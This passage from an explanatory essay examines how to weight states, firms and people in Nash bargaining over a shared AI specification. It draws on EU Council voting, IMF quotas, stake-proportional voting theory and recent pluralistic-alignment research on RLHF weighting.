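Square-root weights thus equalise influence in this case if representatives pass on only the majority's view and people in the same country form their opinions independently. Many governments would meet the first condition, but opinions are independent in hardly any country. If opinions are correlated so that the chance of a tie falls as 1/n, proportional weights equalise influence even when representatives pass on only the majority's view.

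It is more honest to defend square-root weights in bargaining as a compromise. The square root of n is the geometric mean of 1, the weight a constituency of n people would get if constituencies counted equally, and n, the weight it would get if people did. Parties that can't agree on which should count may find this midpoint easy to accept. Unlike Penrose's argument, this defence gives no reason to prefer an exponent of 1/2 to 0.4 or 0.6. Any exponent below 1 also rewards a constituency for splitting up.

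### Counting both states and people

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states adopt laws, once used voting weights close to the midpoint between equal weights and weights proportional to population, but has since moved away from them. Under the Treaty of Nice, Germany had 8.4% of the votes with 16.3% of the population, and Malta had 0.8% of the votes with 0.1% of the population. Kurz and colleagues calculate that the weights were roughly proportional to population to the power 0.47.

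The Treaty of Lisbon replaced these weights with a double majority, which has applied in full since 2017. A proposal from the European Commission passes if at least 55% of the member states, currently 15 of the 27, vote for it and those states contain at least 65% of the Union's population. If the proposal comes from elsewhere, the first threshold is usually 72%. Blocking a proposal on population grounds takes at least four states, so the three largest can't do it alone, although they have well over 35% of the population. The draft constitution of 2003, which Barberà and Jackson examined, would have set the thresholds at 50% of states and 60% of the population.

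With three members, the same coalitions would win under the basic thresholds as under the earlier rule that required a majority of both constituencies and people. The four-state condition cannot apply to a group of three. A would therefore have a Shapley–Shubik weight of 2/3 again, and the three would adopt the compromise if they looked for consensus.

The double majority is an imperfect precedent, because it lets the Council bind a state that voted against a law. The member states share a court, a budget and decades of joint legislation, yet they have kept unanimity on taxation and most foreign policy. Governments that share none of these are unlikely to give up their veto over an AI specification more readily. They could still count states and people separately, instead of looking for the one correct exponent.

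The US Electoral College combines equal and population-based representation in a way that applies more directly to weights. Each state gets two votes plus a number based on its population. California has 11.9% of the population and 10.2% of the votes, while Wyoming has 0.2% of the population and 0.6% of the votes. If A, B and C divided about 17% of the total weight equally and the rest by population, A's weight would fall to 0.7. The compromise would then be the solution again, and C's guarantee would rise from 0.031 to 0.082. However, the equal part rewards splitting, because if A became two states, each would receive its own equal share.

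The parties can also calculate the agreement under both equal and proportional weights and negotiate only over the difference. If the compromise in the three-constituency example were worth 0.8 to everyone instead of 0.7, both calculations would give the same specification, and the parties could adopt it without deciding whether to weight states equally or by population.

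## Weights by stake

Population weights give every person the same influence, even when a decision matters far more to some people than to others. Suppose the specification governs an AI system that runs C's only power grid, while A and B use the same system to schedule deliveries. A bad rule could leave people in C without heating in winter, but in A and B it would only delay some parcels.

Nash's rule ignores this difference. If everything in the negotiation, including its failure, comes to matter ten times as much to C, then C's utilities and its disagreement payoff are all ten times as large. C's factor in the weighted product becomes

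(10u_C − 10d_C)^w_C = 10^w_C × (u_C − d_C)^w_C

The extra 10^w_C is the same for every agreement, so the same agreement still has the largest product.

The rule responds to how much a party cares about one clause compared with another. Suppose A and C have equal weights and must settle two clauses, each of which can follow A's wishes or C's. A values each clause at 0.5, while C values the first at 0.9 and the second at 0.1, and both get zero if the talks fail. Nash's rule gives C the first clause and A the second. If C valued the clauses at 9 and 1 instead, the agreement would be the same. A party thus gets its way where it cares most, but gains nothing from caring more about every clause. Giving more influence to a party with more at stake therefore requires including its stake in the weights.

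### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), argue that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes. A person's stake is how much the choice affects her interests, which they understand as human flourishing and not just money or feelings. Someone in A who is outraged by how C runs its grid, but whose life it doesn't affect, has no stake in it. Equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey think is the case in national elections.

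Brighouse and Fleurbaey find equal votes disrespectful when stakes differ greatly, even though people usually defend them as a sign of equal respect, because people who are hardly affected can overrule those whose lives depend on the result. They also appeal to autonomy. Most of us accept that a person should decide alone on matters that concern only her, and that a town should decide local matters. Giving people power in proportion to their stakes extends this idea to matters that concern several people unequally.

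Their last argument is a theorem about majority votes. For each pair of options, each person's vote is weighted by how much the choice affects her interests. Suppose a clause would benefit each person in A by 1 unit, harm each person in C by 30, and leave B unaffected. A's people have a combined weight of 100 million, C's have 120 million, and B's have zero, so the clause fails. Each side's weight equals its total gain or loss, so the winning option is always the one with the larger sum of interests. The theorem also allows gains to count for more when they go to people who are badly off. For example, if we count the square root of each person's interests, a rise from 1 to 2 has about eight times the weight of a rise from 100 to 101.

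Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that knowing people's stakes doesn't make voting unnecessary, because we often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. The parties to a bargain could therefore fix the weights before any representative reports a preference. Rules for grid software clearly matter a lot to C, even if nobody has yet asked C which rules it wants.

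Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also want votes weighted by how much a decision affects people, but they object to measuring this with a theory of social justice. On their reading, if one person is slightly worse off than justice requires and another is well-off but has life plans that depend on the decision, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give the first person the larger stake. The theorem's formula gives this result only if the priority for the worse-off is extreme, because a person whom the decision barely affects has a weight close to zero.

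Their stronger objection is that people disagree about what justice requires, and choosing weights that assume one theory of justice settles that disagreement before anyone has voted. Governments that disagree about how much priority to give poor people would face the same problem when they set bargaining weights.

### The return of interpersonal comparison

Weights by stake require a comparison between people that Nash's axioms avoid. In the utility theory he used, it is meaningless to say that a person in C has 100 times the stake of a person in A. Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge that their theorem relies on such comparisons. Some are easy to make, since losing heating in winter is clearly worse than getting a parcel late. But if one government thinks it is 20 times worse and another thinks 200 times, observing people's choices under risk will not settle the disagreement.

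The parties can at least confine the comparison of stakes to the weights, where everyone can see and dispute it. If they fix the weights first, using information other than the reported utilities, each representative can still report utilities on any scale without affecting the agreement.

### When C has the most at stake

Suppose each person in C has 100 times the stake of a person in A or B. C's 4 million people then count as 400 million, and the total is 525 million. The weights are 0.190 for A, 0.048 for B and 0.762 for C. Since C's weight exceeds 0.7, the solution is a lottery that selects C's ideal specification with about 21% probability and the compromise otherwise. C gains 0.762, and A and B each gain 0.556.

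The table shows how the agreement changes with the stake of a person in C, relative to a person elsewhere.

| Relative stake of a person in C | Weights of A, B and C | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.775, 0.194, 0.031 | 0.775 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 10 | 0.606, 0.152, 0.242 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 50 | 0.308, 0.077, 0.615 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 100 | 0.190, 0.048, 0.762 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.762 |
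| 1,000 | 0.024, 0.006, 0.970 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.970 |

The parties adopt the compromise for any ratio between about 4.5 and 73, so if one government believes the ratio is 10 and another believes it is 50, they do not need to resolve their disagreement. Precision matters only outside that range, which would be narrower if the compromise were worse.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem doesn't justify using these weights in a Nash product. With a ratio of 100, C's ideal has a total value of 400 million and the compromise has 367.5 million. Weighted majority voting would therefore select C's ideal and leave 125 million people with nothing. The weighted Nash solution gives those people 0.556 but produces a lower total. A defender of stake weights in bargaining must rely on the arguments from respect and autonomy, or explain why a party's guaranteed share of its best deal should rise with its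 stake.

Using one weight per party for a whole negotiation also creates a problem. Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes separately for each pair of options, because a person may care a great deal about the choice between one pair and very little about the choice between another. The weighted Nash solution needs a single number for each party. An obvious choice is how much better the party's best option is for it than no agreement, but this makes the weights depend on the list of options.

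Suppose A's ideal turns out to be technically impossible. A's best option is now the compromise, so its total stake falls from 100 million to 70 million. C's weight rises to 0.808, and the gains of A and B fall from 0.556 to 0.448, although A's ideal had no chance of being chosen. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. The parties can avoid this by fixing the weights before they draft any specifications.

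### Keeping reluctant members in

A party may refuse to join if it expects weights based on stakes to work against it. *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power* (Macé and Treibich, 2021) studies this problem for groups that vote. In the model, countries decide whether to cooperate before they know which proposals will come up. If all agree, they vote on a series of proposals. Otherwise, each continues to act on its own.

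A country's stake is the average amount it gains from a proposal it likes plus the average amount it loses from one it dislikes. Giving countries votes in proportion to their stakes maximizes total utility, as in the model of Barberà and Jackson.

*On the Weights of Sovereign Nations* (Macé and Treibich, 2018) gives an example in which five countries vote on embargoes against tax havens. An embargo works only if all five apply it. The first country gains 1 from an embargo with probability 1/3 and loses 2 with probability 2/3. Each of the others gains 2 with probability 2/3 and loses 1 with probability 1/3. The table gives the average utility per proposal.

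| Rule | First country | Each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| One vote each, simple majority | −0.49 | 0.94 | 3.26 |
| Three votes for the first country, simple majority | 0.07 | 0.60 | 2.47 |
| Three votes for the first country, two-thirds majority | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.68 |

Every country has a stake of 3, so the efficient rule gives each one vote. The first country would do worse under this rule than alone, so it would stay out. If it has three votes instead, it can pass an embargo with any one partner, and only the other four together can outvote it. It then does exactly as well as it would alone, which is just enough to make it join.

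This works only if someone can force an outvoted country to comply. Otherwise the country will weigh its immediate loss against the value of continued cooperation. If each proposal counts for 5/6 as much as the one before, future cooperation is worth five times its average benefit per proposal. The first country would therefore accept a loss of 2 only if cooperation brought it, on average, at least 0.4 more per proposal than acting alone.

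The best rule that all five will obey requires two thirds of the seven votes, which gives the first country a veto. Cooperation then brings that country only 0.23 more per proposal, but it never has to apply an embargo it opposes. Each of the others gets 0.21 more. Five times that is slightly over 1, so they will comply even when an embargo leaves them worse off by 1.

In general, the only reason to give a country more votes than its stake justifies is that it would otherwise have too little incentive to cooperate. If countries differ only in population and decisions can be enforced, the best weights are proportional to population, with a minimum for the smallest countries. Macé and Treibich see a historical parallel in the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, where small states threatened to leave over proportional representation and obtained equal representation in the Senate.

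Much of this is unnecessary when the parties bargain over a single specification. Everyone already has a veto and gains from the agreement, so no party needs extra weight to make it sign. Nash's rule also already favours reluctant parties, so adding weight for reluctance would count it twice. In Macé and Treibich's model, countries choose their voting rule by Nash bargaining, and those that gain less from cooperation receive more votes relative to their stakes. Because Nash's rule compares percentage changes, a country that gains half as much as another gets twice as many votes per unit of stake.

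The model becomes relevant again if the parties plan to amend the specification by majority vote. They would then lose their vetoes, so a constituency that expected to be outvoted might demand extra votes or a veto over certain clauses before joining. Such concessions go to the parties that need the agreement least, which can partly defeat the purpose of stake weights.

### Exposure, money and self-report

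Stake weights require a measure of stake. One possibility is exposure to harm, such as the number of people who would lose power under a badly chosen rule multiplied by the expected length of the outage. The world model that a verifier uses to check the system might already contain such estimates, and engineers from every constituency could examine them. Exposure also adds up across people, so a constituency would not gain weight by splitting.

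A patient who misses out on a treatment because the specification is too strict also has a stake, though, so harm is only part of it. A government could also increase its weight by connecting more hospitals to the system, which would reward the dependence that a safety agreement might be meant to limit. Basing the weights on figures from before the talks would reduce this incentive.

Economic share is easier to measure, but money is a poor guide to how much a decision matters. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, a 500-dollar loss harms someone who earns 5,000 dollars a year about ten times as much as someone who earns 50,000, yet a weight based on dollars treats the two losses as equal.

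Angell and Huseby discuss the worry that stake weights would give rich people more votes because they own more. They reply that the strength of an interest need not depend on the amount of money involved, so a few poor people who would lose a site central to their way of life may together have more at stake than a billionaire with an investment. Their reply is a reasonable defence of stake weights, but it counts against measuring stakes by economic share.

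Letting the parties report their own stakes instead would reward exaggeration. If C claims a ratio of 200 instead of 100, its weight and its gain both rise to 0.865, and the others' gains fall to 0.315. A and B would then have a strong reason to inflate their own claims. If all three multiplied their claims by the same factor, the weights would return to their original values.

A fixed budget of influence would prevent this. Angell and Huseby describe a proposal by Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them, so nobody can claim that everything matters more. But Nash's rule already does something similar across the clauses of one agreement, and a fixed budget gives no extra weight to a constituency with a high stake in all of them. Angell and Huseby object that a person would have less say over one decision merely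 because she also has a say in others.

Setting the weights from outside data removes the incentive to exaggerate overall stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that once the weights are fixed, honest voting is the best strategy in a weighted majority vote. In bargaining, however, a representative can still gain by misstating what each specification is worth compared with the others, as Greta did when she understated her gain from Q.

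### The IMF's quota formula

Another way to discourage exaggeration is to charge for weight. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crises, assigns each member a quota that determines its financial contribution and most of its votes, so a member that wants more votes must contribute more. The drawback is that this favors rich countries. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026) finds that where votes have a fixed price, richer countries accumulate more power because the price is lower relative to their GDP.

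The IMF calculates quotas from measured quantities. According to Pogled.info's *Прагът от 15 процента*, the formula has four components:

| Component | Share of the formula |
|---|---|
| GDP | 50% |
| Openness to trade and other cross-border payments | 30% |
| Variability of foreign receipts and capital flows | 15% |
| International reserves | 5% |

Openness and variability come closest to measuring a stake, because a country that depends on volatile foreign income is more likely to need a loan. GDP and reserves relate more to what a country can contribute. The formula then raises the weighted sum to the power 0.95, which slightly favours small members, so a country 25 times as large as another on every component gets a calculated quota about 21 times as large.

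However, the formula does not set the actual quotas. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, distinguishes the calculated shares from the actual ones, which members negotiate. Members last changed the actual shares in the review that ended in 2010. They had agreed on the formula in 2008, but Boston University (2025) wrote that applying it appeared politically unfeasible.

In 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50% increase in quotas but did not resolve how to redistribute them. The increase still needed approval from the US Congress in April 2026, according to Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026). The governors had also set a deadline of June 2025 for possible approaches to redistribution, including a new formula. The review meant to produce the new formula ends in 2028, according to Boston University Global Development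 Policy Center's *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*.

Ekeghe's *How Quiet Reform May Reshape IMF's Leadership Selection Process* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the IMF's ministerial committee adopted by consensus guiding principles on quotas and governance. That September, finance ministers and central bank governors from the BRICS group of emerging economies again called for reform, according to Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026).

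The choice of measure is contentious because it can determine who has a veto. Major IMF decisions need 85% of the votes, and Pogled.info puts the United States at 16.5%, enough to block them on its own. It also reports that, adjusted for price differences, the United States produced 14.83% of world output in 2025 and China 19.61%. If votes followed this measure alone, the United States would lose its veto. TRT World's *BRICS finance ministers make unified proposal for IMF reforms* reports that the ministers proposed a formula based on economic output and purchasing power.

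The IMF (2025) publishes each member's figures for every component, so a lack of data is less of an obstacle to changing the weights than opposition from members who would lose votes, who can block or delay a change. An AI agreement could avoid this by updating its weights automatically on fixed dates unless the parties agreed otherwise. But a party that expected to lose weight at every update would have good reason to refuse such a clause at the start.

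## Nations, firms and institutions as parties to an AI specification

Every weighting rule so far assumes that each person belongs to exactly one constituency. This is roughly true when only states negotiate, but when firms and international bodies also take part, several parties may represent the same people.

A state can claim to represent all its residents or only its citizens. A firm's directors answer to its shareholders, but the firm may claim to speak for its users, who would have to live with the specification. The two groups can want different things. A firm might have 70 million users and 50,000 shareholders, and the shareholders might profit from a loose specification that makes the product easier to sell. If the firm's weight comes from its users, its representative should report the users' gains. An international body usually answers to its member governments, which may already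 have their own seats.

### Counting each person once

Suppose a firm, F, joins constituencies A, B and C in the bargaining. Of its 70 million users, 60 million live in A and 10 million in B. If each party's weight equals the number of people it represents, the weights of A, B, C and F are 100, 25, 4 and 70 million. These add up to 199 million, but there are only 129 million people. If every representative reports the geometric mean of its members' gains, each F user's gain enters the weighted product twice and everyone else's enters once.

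To avoid this, each person can divide one unit of weight among their representatives. Let sᵢₖ be the part that person i gives to representative k, so that each person's parts sum to one. Representative k's weight, Wₖ, is the total it receives. It reports a geometric mean in which each member counts according to the part they gave:

Gₖ = (the product of gᵢ^sᵢₖ over its members)^(1/Wₖ)

The weighted product raises this report, Gₖ, to the power Wₖ, which cancels the root. Person i's gain therefore has a total exponent of sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … = 1. The result is the same as if all 129 million people bargained in person, however they divide their units.

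If every user gives half a unit to their state and half to the firm, the weights are 70 for A, 20 for B, 4 for C and 35 for F. These add up to 129.

The division does matter if the firm reports something other than its users' gains. For example, if F has the same preferences and fallback as A's representative, perhaps because A's ideal specification suits F's business, the solution depends on the combined weight of A and F.

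| How F's users count | Combined weight of A and F | A's gain | Gain of B and of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only through their state | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.525 |
| Fully through both | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.340 |
| Half through each | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.434 |

Dividing the units removes about half of the loss that F's seat causes B and C. The rest remains because half the weight of B's 10 million users goes to a firm that argues against B's government. If those users could leave their whole units with B, the agreement would be the same as without the firm. People should therefore be able to choose how to divide their unit, which should go to their state by default.

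An equal division among all of a person's representatives would also reward firms for splitting up. If F became two companies that both served all 70 million users, each user would have three representatives, and the two companies would together receive two thirds of the users' weight, or 46.7 million instead of 35 million. Reserving half of each user's weight for the state and letting all firms share the other half would prevent this. Someone would still have to check the number of users, since one person can have several accounts and some accounts belong to no one.

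The same method works for an international body. If a union of B and C gets its own seat while both governments keep theirs, the union's weight should be subtracted from the governments' weights.

### People without a seat

If firms negotiated alone, the 59 million people who don't use F's system, including everyone in C, would have no weight. The system could still affect many of them, because a system that screens DNA orders protects or endangers people who have never heard of it. Talks between A and B alone would also leave out C's four million people. Giving every state a seat would represent most non-users, though a government may know little about how another country's AI system affects its people.

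Stateless people have no government of their own. If weights are based on the number of residents, stateless people add to the weight of the government of the country where they live, which may have refused them citizenship. If that government ignores their interests, their presence only strengthens a representative who argues for others. The same can happen to any minority that its government neglects. To solve this, the negotiators would have to give such groups their own representative and transfer their share of the weight from the state.

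Future people are harder to include because their number depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose A, B and C together have 1.29 million births a year. A representative of everyone born in the next 100 years would have half the total weight. Over 1,000 years, the share would be 91%, and people alive today would have little influence over the systems they use. The representative would also have to guess what the unborn will want and how they would fare without an agreement. A limit on what the parties may agree to could protect future people without giving them a weight.

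### Who has a seat now

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, so they don't bargain for constituencies. No more than two may have the same nationality, whatever their country's population. The panel assesses evidence and does not prescribe policy, while the dialogue is a forum for governments and other interested parties to exchange views. Neither has a procedure for bargaining over a binding specification.

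Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic write and publish specifications for their own models. Each firm makes the final decision about what its specification says, so governments and the public have only as much influence as the firm allows or the law requires.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They used Polis, an online platform that sorts participants into groups with similar opinions. Polis measures consensus across groups by roughly multiplying the share of each group that agrees with a statement. Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small group support a statement, it scores 0.18. If 60% of each group support another statement, it scores 0.36. The second statement ranks higher even though only 60% of all participants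 support it, compared with 83% for the first.

This measure resembles Nash's original rule, with the opinion groups as parties and their approval rates as gains. Each group has an exponent of one, whatever its size. None of these arrangements uses a weighted Nash rule.

### Weighting groups in AI training

Some researchers have built explicit weights into the training of AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people choose the better of two responses, and a statistical model learns from their choices to score responses. Further training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. If a developer pools everyone's comparisons without reweighting them, a group that supplies twice as many as another has twice the weight, even if nobody intended this.

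*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which pooling also hides a compromise. Half the population values three options at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. Every pair of options ties in the pooled comparisons, so training could select either extreme. If the developer records which party made each comparison and learns the two sets of values separately, Nash's rule selects the middle option, because the product of the two parties' values is 1/4 for that option and zero for each extreme.

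The method learns each party's values from that party's comparisons, but assumes that the parties' values share some structure, so data from one party improves the estimates for the others. It then scores each candidate policy by its lowest Nash product across all the values that are still plausible given the data. This avoids choosing a policy that looks good only because the data about it is poor.

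Zhong and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 24 parties, three situations and nine possible actions in each. Half of the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the others. The method came closer to the best possible Nash product than learning each party's values independently or fitting one model to the pooled data. More data did not close the gap for the pooled models, even when each party had equal weight in the pool. The pooled models therefore fell short because they replaced different preferences with a single set of values, and no choice of weights could correct that.

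The method can also maximise the average value across parties or the value to the worst-off party. Zhong and colleagues analyse only equal weights for all parties in each case. They assume that people report their preferences honestly, and leave overlapping membership to future research.

Comparisons between responses also don't determine where a party's utility scale should start. Adding a constant to the value of every response leaves all the comparisons unchanged, but it can change the Nash solution. In the three-constituency example, if the parties have population weights and must choose one specification outright, the compromise wins when disagreement counts as zero. Adding 1 to every utility gives A's ideal a weighted product of 2^0.775, or about 1.71, which beats the compromise at 1.70. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on this constant. They also describe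 the bargaining version, which subtracts each party's own zero point. To find that point, a developer would have to ask people to compare responses with what they would get without an agreement.

### Proportional responses without a product

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses population differently, aiming for a model that gives each response with a probability roughly proportional to the share of people who like it best. When there are only two possible responses, standard RLHF without a penalty for departing from the original model always gives the one the majority prefers, even if the majority is 50.1%. So does Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which is named after the Nash equilibrium, not the Nash bargaining solution.

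The method does not require data on who belongs to which group. For each response, it finds the share of people who prefer that response to the alternative it does worst against. This share is an upper limit on the share of people whose favourite is that response. The method then makes each response's probability proportional to its limit.

With two options, the limits equal the exact population shares. In the earlier case where 51 million of 129 million people preferred the strict specification, the method would select it 39.5% of the time, the same rate as if everyone had bargained in person under Nash's rule.

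The results can be very different when a compromise is available. In the three-constituency example, the limits are 77.5% for A's ideal, 19.4% for B's, 3.1% for C's and 22.5% for the compromise. After scaling, Kim and colleagues' method selects the compromise only 18.4% of the time. A's expected gain is 0.761, B's is 0.287 and C's is 0.154. The population-weighted Nash solution gives them 0.775, 0.525 and 0.525, so all three would prefer it. Their method takes into account that people prefer their own ideal to the compromise, but not how much they value the compromise.

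They tested the method with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Their measure of proportionality divides each film's probability by the share of people who like it best, and takes the lowest result. RLHF and NLHF both scored zero, while the proportional method scored 0.487. But people preferred the proportional method's choice to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for NLHF. A setting in the method lets developers trade one measure against the other.

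Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with their method and with a standard alternative.

| Test | Proportionality: new method | Proportionality: standard method | Preferred to original model: new method | Preferred to original model: standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colours | 0.088 | 0.000 | 61.6% | 85.7% |
| Level of expertise | 0.143 | 0.132 | 76.1% | 77.0% |
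| Style of response | 0.501 | 0.379 | 84.0% | 84.8% |

The gain in proportionality was clear for style and small for expertise. Those two tests used another AI model, GPT-4.1, to choose between responses and classify them, which Kim and colleagues say introduced noise. The evaluators in the colour test were also simulated. The experiments show that the method can work in a language model but provide little evidence about real populations.

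### Learned weights

*Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (Shamsian, Navon and colleagues, 2023) uses the weighted Nash solution to train one model on several tasks. It treats the tasks as parties with different weights that bargain at each training step over how to change the model. A task's gain is the rate at which the change reduces the model's error on that task. If the tasks don't reach agreement, the model stays as it is.

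Suppose two tasks improve with changes in perpendicular directions. A step of length 1 can go entirely in one task's direction or partly in both, and the squares of the two gains must sum to one. The weighted Nash solution gives each task a gain equal to the square root of its weight, so weights of 0.775 and 0.225 give gains of 0.88 and 0.47. When the directions partly align, each task also benefits from the other's influence on the step, and the calculation is more complicated.

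The method adjusts the weights every 25 steps to reduce the error on one main task, using a separate batch of training data, so nobody has to choose them in advance. In one test, a model learned to label objects, estimate depth and determine the angles of surfaces in indoor photographs. Its average performance was 6.8% better with learned weights than that of separate models trained for each task, and 4.8% better with equal weights. On street scenes, the improvements were 5.2% and 3.2%. On image classification with 5,000 labelled examples, accuracy was 87.0% with learned weights and 86.7% with equal weights, a difference smaller than the reported uncertainty.

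These weights measure how useful each task is to the main one. In one example, the method learned to ignore a harmful task completely. That is desirable for tasks, but if the parties were constituencies, it would mean reducing a constituency's weight because its preferences interfered with someone else's goal. It would then be hard to decide who should choose the main goal.

Later work has applied the approach to language models, but the parties are still not groups of people. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) uses the equal-weight version with a model's training objectives as the parties. In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Language Models with Context Selection and Target Weighting* (2026), the parties are portions of the training material, which share a fixed total amount of influence. Each portion is weighted by its measured usefulness and receives influence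 in proportion to that weight, up to a cap.

### From weights to the finished model

A group's weight in training can differ greatly from its influence on the finished model. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compares where RLHF settles with the best possible weighting of its training sources. At the best weighting, a small change in any one source's influence would have no effect on total welfare. RLHF only makes the weighted average of these effects zero. For example, suppose two sources have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and slightly increasing the first source's influence would raise welfare by 1 unit, while doing the same for the second would lower it by 4. The weighted average is zero, but changing the weights would still improve the result.

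*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies weights at an earlier stage, when a developer decides whose preferences to ask about. Consulting people is expensive, so an AI model guesses most of their answers. Each person's utility is how accurately the training data represent their preferences. The method chooses the questions that most increase a weighted total of these utilities. One version of the total uses logarithms, as the weighted Nash solution does. The main experiments instead use a plain weighted sum and a version that gives much more priority to people whose preferences the data represent badly.

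In experiments with simulated people and a budget that covered 20% of the comparisons, Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of each member of a random 10% of the population, giving the group 18% of the total weight. Under the plain sum, the group received over a third of the questions, and its utility rose by 9 to 10 percentage points. The effect was smaller under the version that gives more priority to badly represented people. The group's utility was then about 4 points higher than with equal weights under the plain sum, while the average across everyone was at most 0.2 points lower.

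These differences almost disappeared after training. Ding and colleagues trained models on data from two of the simulated populations under four combinations of weights and priorities. For people whose data was used in training, each measure of how well the models predicted preferences varied by at most 0.13 percentage points across the four combinations. Choosing questions with the new method instead of at random made a difference of at least 0.37 points. A constituency that negotiates a larger weight in data collection may therefore gain very little from it. The parties would need to test the finished model's behaviour as well as check the weights.

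*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses overlapping groups without assigning weights to them. Its method allows a model to respond differently to users depending on which groups they belong to. Someone might be a resident of A, a nurse and a parent, and the method aims to serve all three groups well at once. Training separately for every combination of groups would be impractical, since 10 groups can overlap in up to 1,024 ways.

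Each group's average utility is compared with what it would get from the best single policy for that group. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's best policy gave it 1.08 times the average utility it got from the new method. The ratio was 1.28 for a method that treated everyone alike.

Small groups still have a statistical disadvantage. The main part of the error in Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee shrinks with the square root of the number of people sampled from the group. If A, B and C were sampled in proportion to their populations, this part would be five times as large for C as for A. Sampling more people from C would reduce its error.

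Parties to an AI agreement could use this approach where constituencies don't need a common rule, such as for the tone of a chatbot's answers. They cannot use it to decide how carefully a system should screen DNA orders, because a pathogen made under one country's loose rule could spread to the others.

### Safety limits before weights

The parties may set a fixed safety limit, such as a maximum probability of catastrophic failure. In a guaranteed-safe system, the verifier would reject any specification that exceeded it. The limit removes these options from the feasible set before the parties compare weighted products, so even a party with 99% of the weight cannot restore them.

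The effect on the agreement depends on which options the limit removes. The table shows the three-constituency example with population weights.

| Permitted specifications | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.775 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| All except A's ideal | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| All except the compromise | 0.775 | 0.194 | 0.031 |

If A's ideal is too dangerous, all three adopt the compromise, whatever their weights. If the compromise is too dangerous, they can only hold a lottery among the three ideals, with probabilities equal to their weights. C then loses almost everything, although its weight is unchanged. Removing B's or C's ideal would not change the agreement, since neither was part of it.

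A party could therefore gain more by influencing the risk limit than by arguing over weights. A might try to have the compromise declared unsafe, and B and C might try to do the same to A's ideal specification. The parties should therefore set the limit before they know which specifications it will exclude, and have people who represent none of them assess each specification. Choosing an acceptable level of risk would still be a political decision.

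The limit should apply to every specification in a lottery, not just to the average. Suppose the maximum is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each year. The compromise carries practically no risk, and A's ideal carries a four-in-a-million chance. A lottery that selects A's ideal with probability 1/4 meets the limit on average, but if it does select A's ideal, everyone faces four times the permitted risk.

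Limits can protect people who have no weight, including future generations. A ban on specifications that risk permanent damage does not require estimating how many people will be born or what they will want. But too strict a limit might exclude every specification that all the parties prefer to no agreement, and the talks would then fail.

### No deployment or unilateral deployment

The disagreement payoffs depend on what happens if negotiations fail. If nobody may deploy the system without an agreement, every party loses the system's benefits. If each party may deploy its own version, those with the best technology lose less, while the others may have to bear risks from systems they did not approve.

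Suppose A, B and C have equal weights and A can build a system worth 0.6 to itself. The table compares three possible consequences of failure. In the last case, A's system also endangers B and C, which leaves each of them 0.2 worse off than if nobody deployed.

| If the talks fail | Disagreement payoff of A | Disagreement payoff of B and of C | A's utility from the agreement | Utility of B and of C from the agreement |
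|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| A deploys alone without harming others | 0.6 | 0 | 0.733 | 0.622 |
| A deploys alone and harms others | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.762 | 0.556 |

A gets a better agreement in the last case because its system would be dangerous to others. The parties agree, so the harm never occurs, but the prospect of it makes B and C more willing to concede. The effect would be extreme with population weights, which would give A 0.976 and B and C only 0.055 each. Under Nash's rule, the ability to harm others counts as ordinary bargaining strength. An arbitrator who considered this threat closer to extortion could measure the gains of B and C from what they would have without A's harmful deployment.

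Because parties can deploy unilaterally, A can also improve its position before and during the talks by preparing its own system for release and by spending less on precautions that would protect only B and C. If several parties do this, they may all enter the talks with more dangerous fallbacks. A binding promise not to deploy before an agreement would remove this incentive, but A would have to give up some of its advantage, and the others would need a way to check that it kept its promise.

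Such a promise would still favour parties that can wait longer. A firm that has borrowed heavily to build the system could go bankrupt while it waits. A party that would rather see no deployment loses nothing by waiting, so it can hold out for a very strict specification.

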